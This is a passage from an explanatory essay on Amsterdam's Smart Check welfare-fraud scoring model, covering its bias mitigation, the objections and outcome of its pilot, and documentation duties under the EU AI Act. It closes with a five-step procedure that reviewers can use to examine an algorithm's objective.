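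To reduce the bias, the developers changed how much weight applicants had in training. Among those worth investigating, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. They did the reverse among applicants not worth investigating. On test data, this nearly equalised the false positive shares. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did a gap between parents and other applicants that the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women.

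The city consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and others, who approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 members that included benefit recipients and their advocates. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected to variables such as year of birth, to the use of so much personal data and to the lack of democratic control. The developers removed some variables, but in March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. Choosing better variables could not resolve this objection, which was to the objective itself. The city went ahead, and the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

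When the software scored nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, the bias reversed. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The journalists found that it flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. But the city said that it seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports notes that the two methods couldn't be compared directly because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. Neither claim about caseworkers is therefore secure.

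The model may have flagged too many people because it learned from data in which most cases merited investigation. Its cut-off of 0.56 was therefore probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the error rates were higher.

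In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. Some of the team had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The city council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision "a bit like no decision". He has a point, because the city required certainty from the software but not from the process the software was meant to replace. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the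 city to deal with the problems recipients faced instead.

### Records that make an objective open to challenge

Outsiders could examine Smart Check because the city disclosed its code, models and documentation. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to Lighthouse's knowledge. The arrangement required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce its earlier split of the data into training and test cases.

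Public summaries are less useful. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, lists the purpose, the data and the human checks, but not the fairness measure. The entry, last updated in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process. It gives no results from the pilot.

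Reward reports are meant to prevent records from going out of date in this way. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed them in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In a reward report, developers write down what they want the system to optimise, why they chose that and how it might fail. They also set a schedule and triggers for review, and log every later change. For Smart Check, the log would have shown the reweighting, the reason for it and any measured effect on parents.

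The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Its high-risk category includes software that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. Annex IV requires technical documentation that covers "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of its parameters, and the reasons and assumptions behind the main design choices. The provider must write this documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and keep it up to date. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

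The documentation is for regulators, so a welfare applicant has no general right to read it. A provider might also try to comply by writing that its system predicts which applications are worth investigating, without justifying the use of past investigations as a guide. But because Annex IV requires reasons and assumptions, a regulator has grounds to ask for that justification.

### A procedure for a reviewer

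An auditor, a council committee or an outside group can use such records to review an objective in five steps. Smart Check shows what each would involve.

1. **Name the bridge premise.** Write down, in one sentence, why the data should guide the decision. For Smart Check, it might be: "The city ought to investigate the kinds of application that its staff found worth investigating in the past." If nobody in the institution will sign the sentence, the review can stop there.

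2. **List rival objectives that fit the same data.** Past investigators may have been looking for large overpayments, for any error at all, or for people they distrusted. Each could explain many of the same 3,400 files. Add at least one objective that critics prefer, even if it needs new data. De Zwart suggested finding people who are entitled to benefits but do not apply.

3. **See whose outcomes change.** Run the rivals on the same applications, as when comparing target variables, and identify the people whom one version flags and another does not. Compare groups that the designers did not think of, such as parents, and combinations such as migrant women. Include a random sample of applications that no version flags, since their errors would otherwise stay hidden.

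4. **Test the disputed cases on directly elicited judgements.** Give the files to caseworkers, benefit recipients and other residents without showing them the scores. Ask "Should the city investigate this person?" and not only "Does this file contain an error?", because the answers may differ. Explain what an investigation involves, repeat some cases on another day and record people's reasons. Also ask whether the city should be scoring applicants at all, because judgements about individual files cannot reveal that objection.

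5. **Fix who may revise the objective, and when.** Spizzirri's warning about objectives that stop changing is a reason to set review dates before launch. The developers might be free to retrain the model, while a new cut-off, fairness measure or target needs the approval of an elected body. The institution should also decide in advance what result would stop the system, how many cases it needs to detect that result, and whether the process that takes over has to pass the same test.
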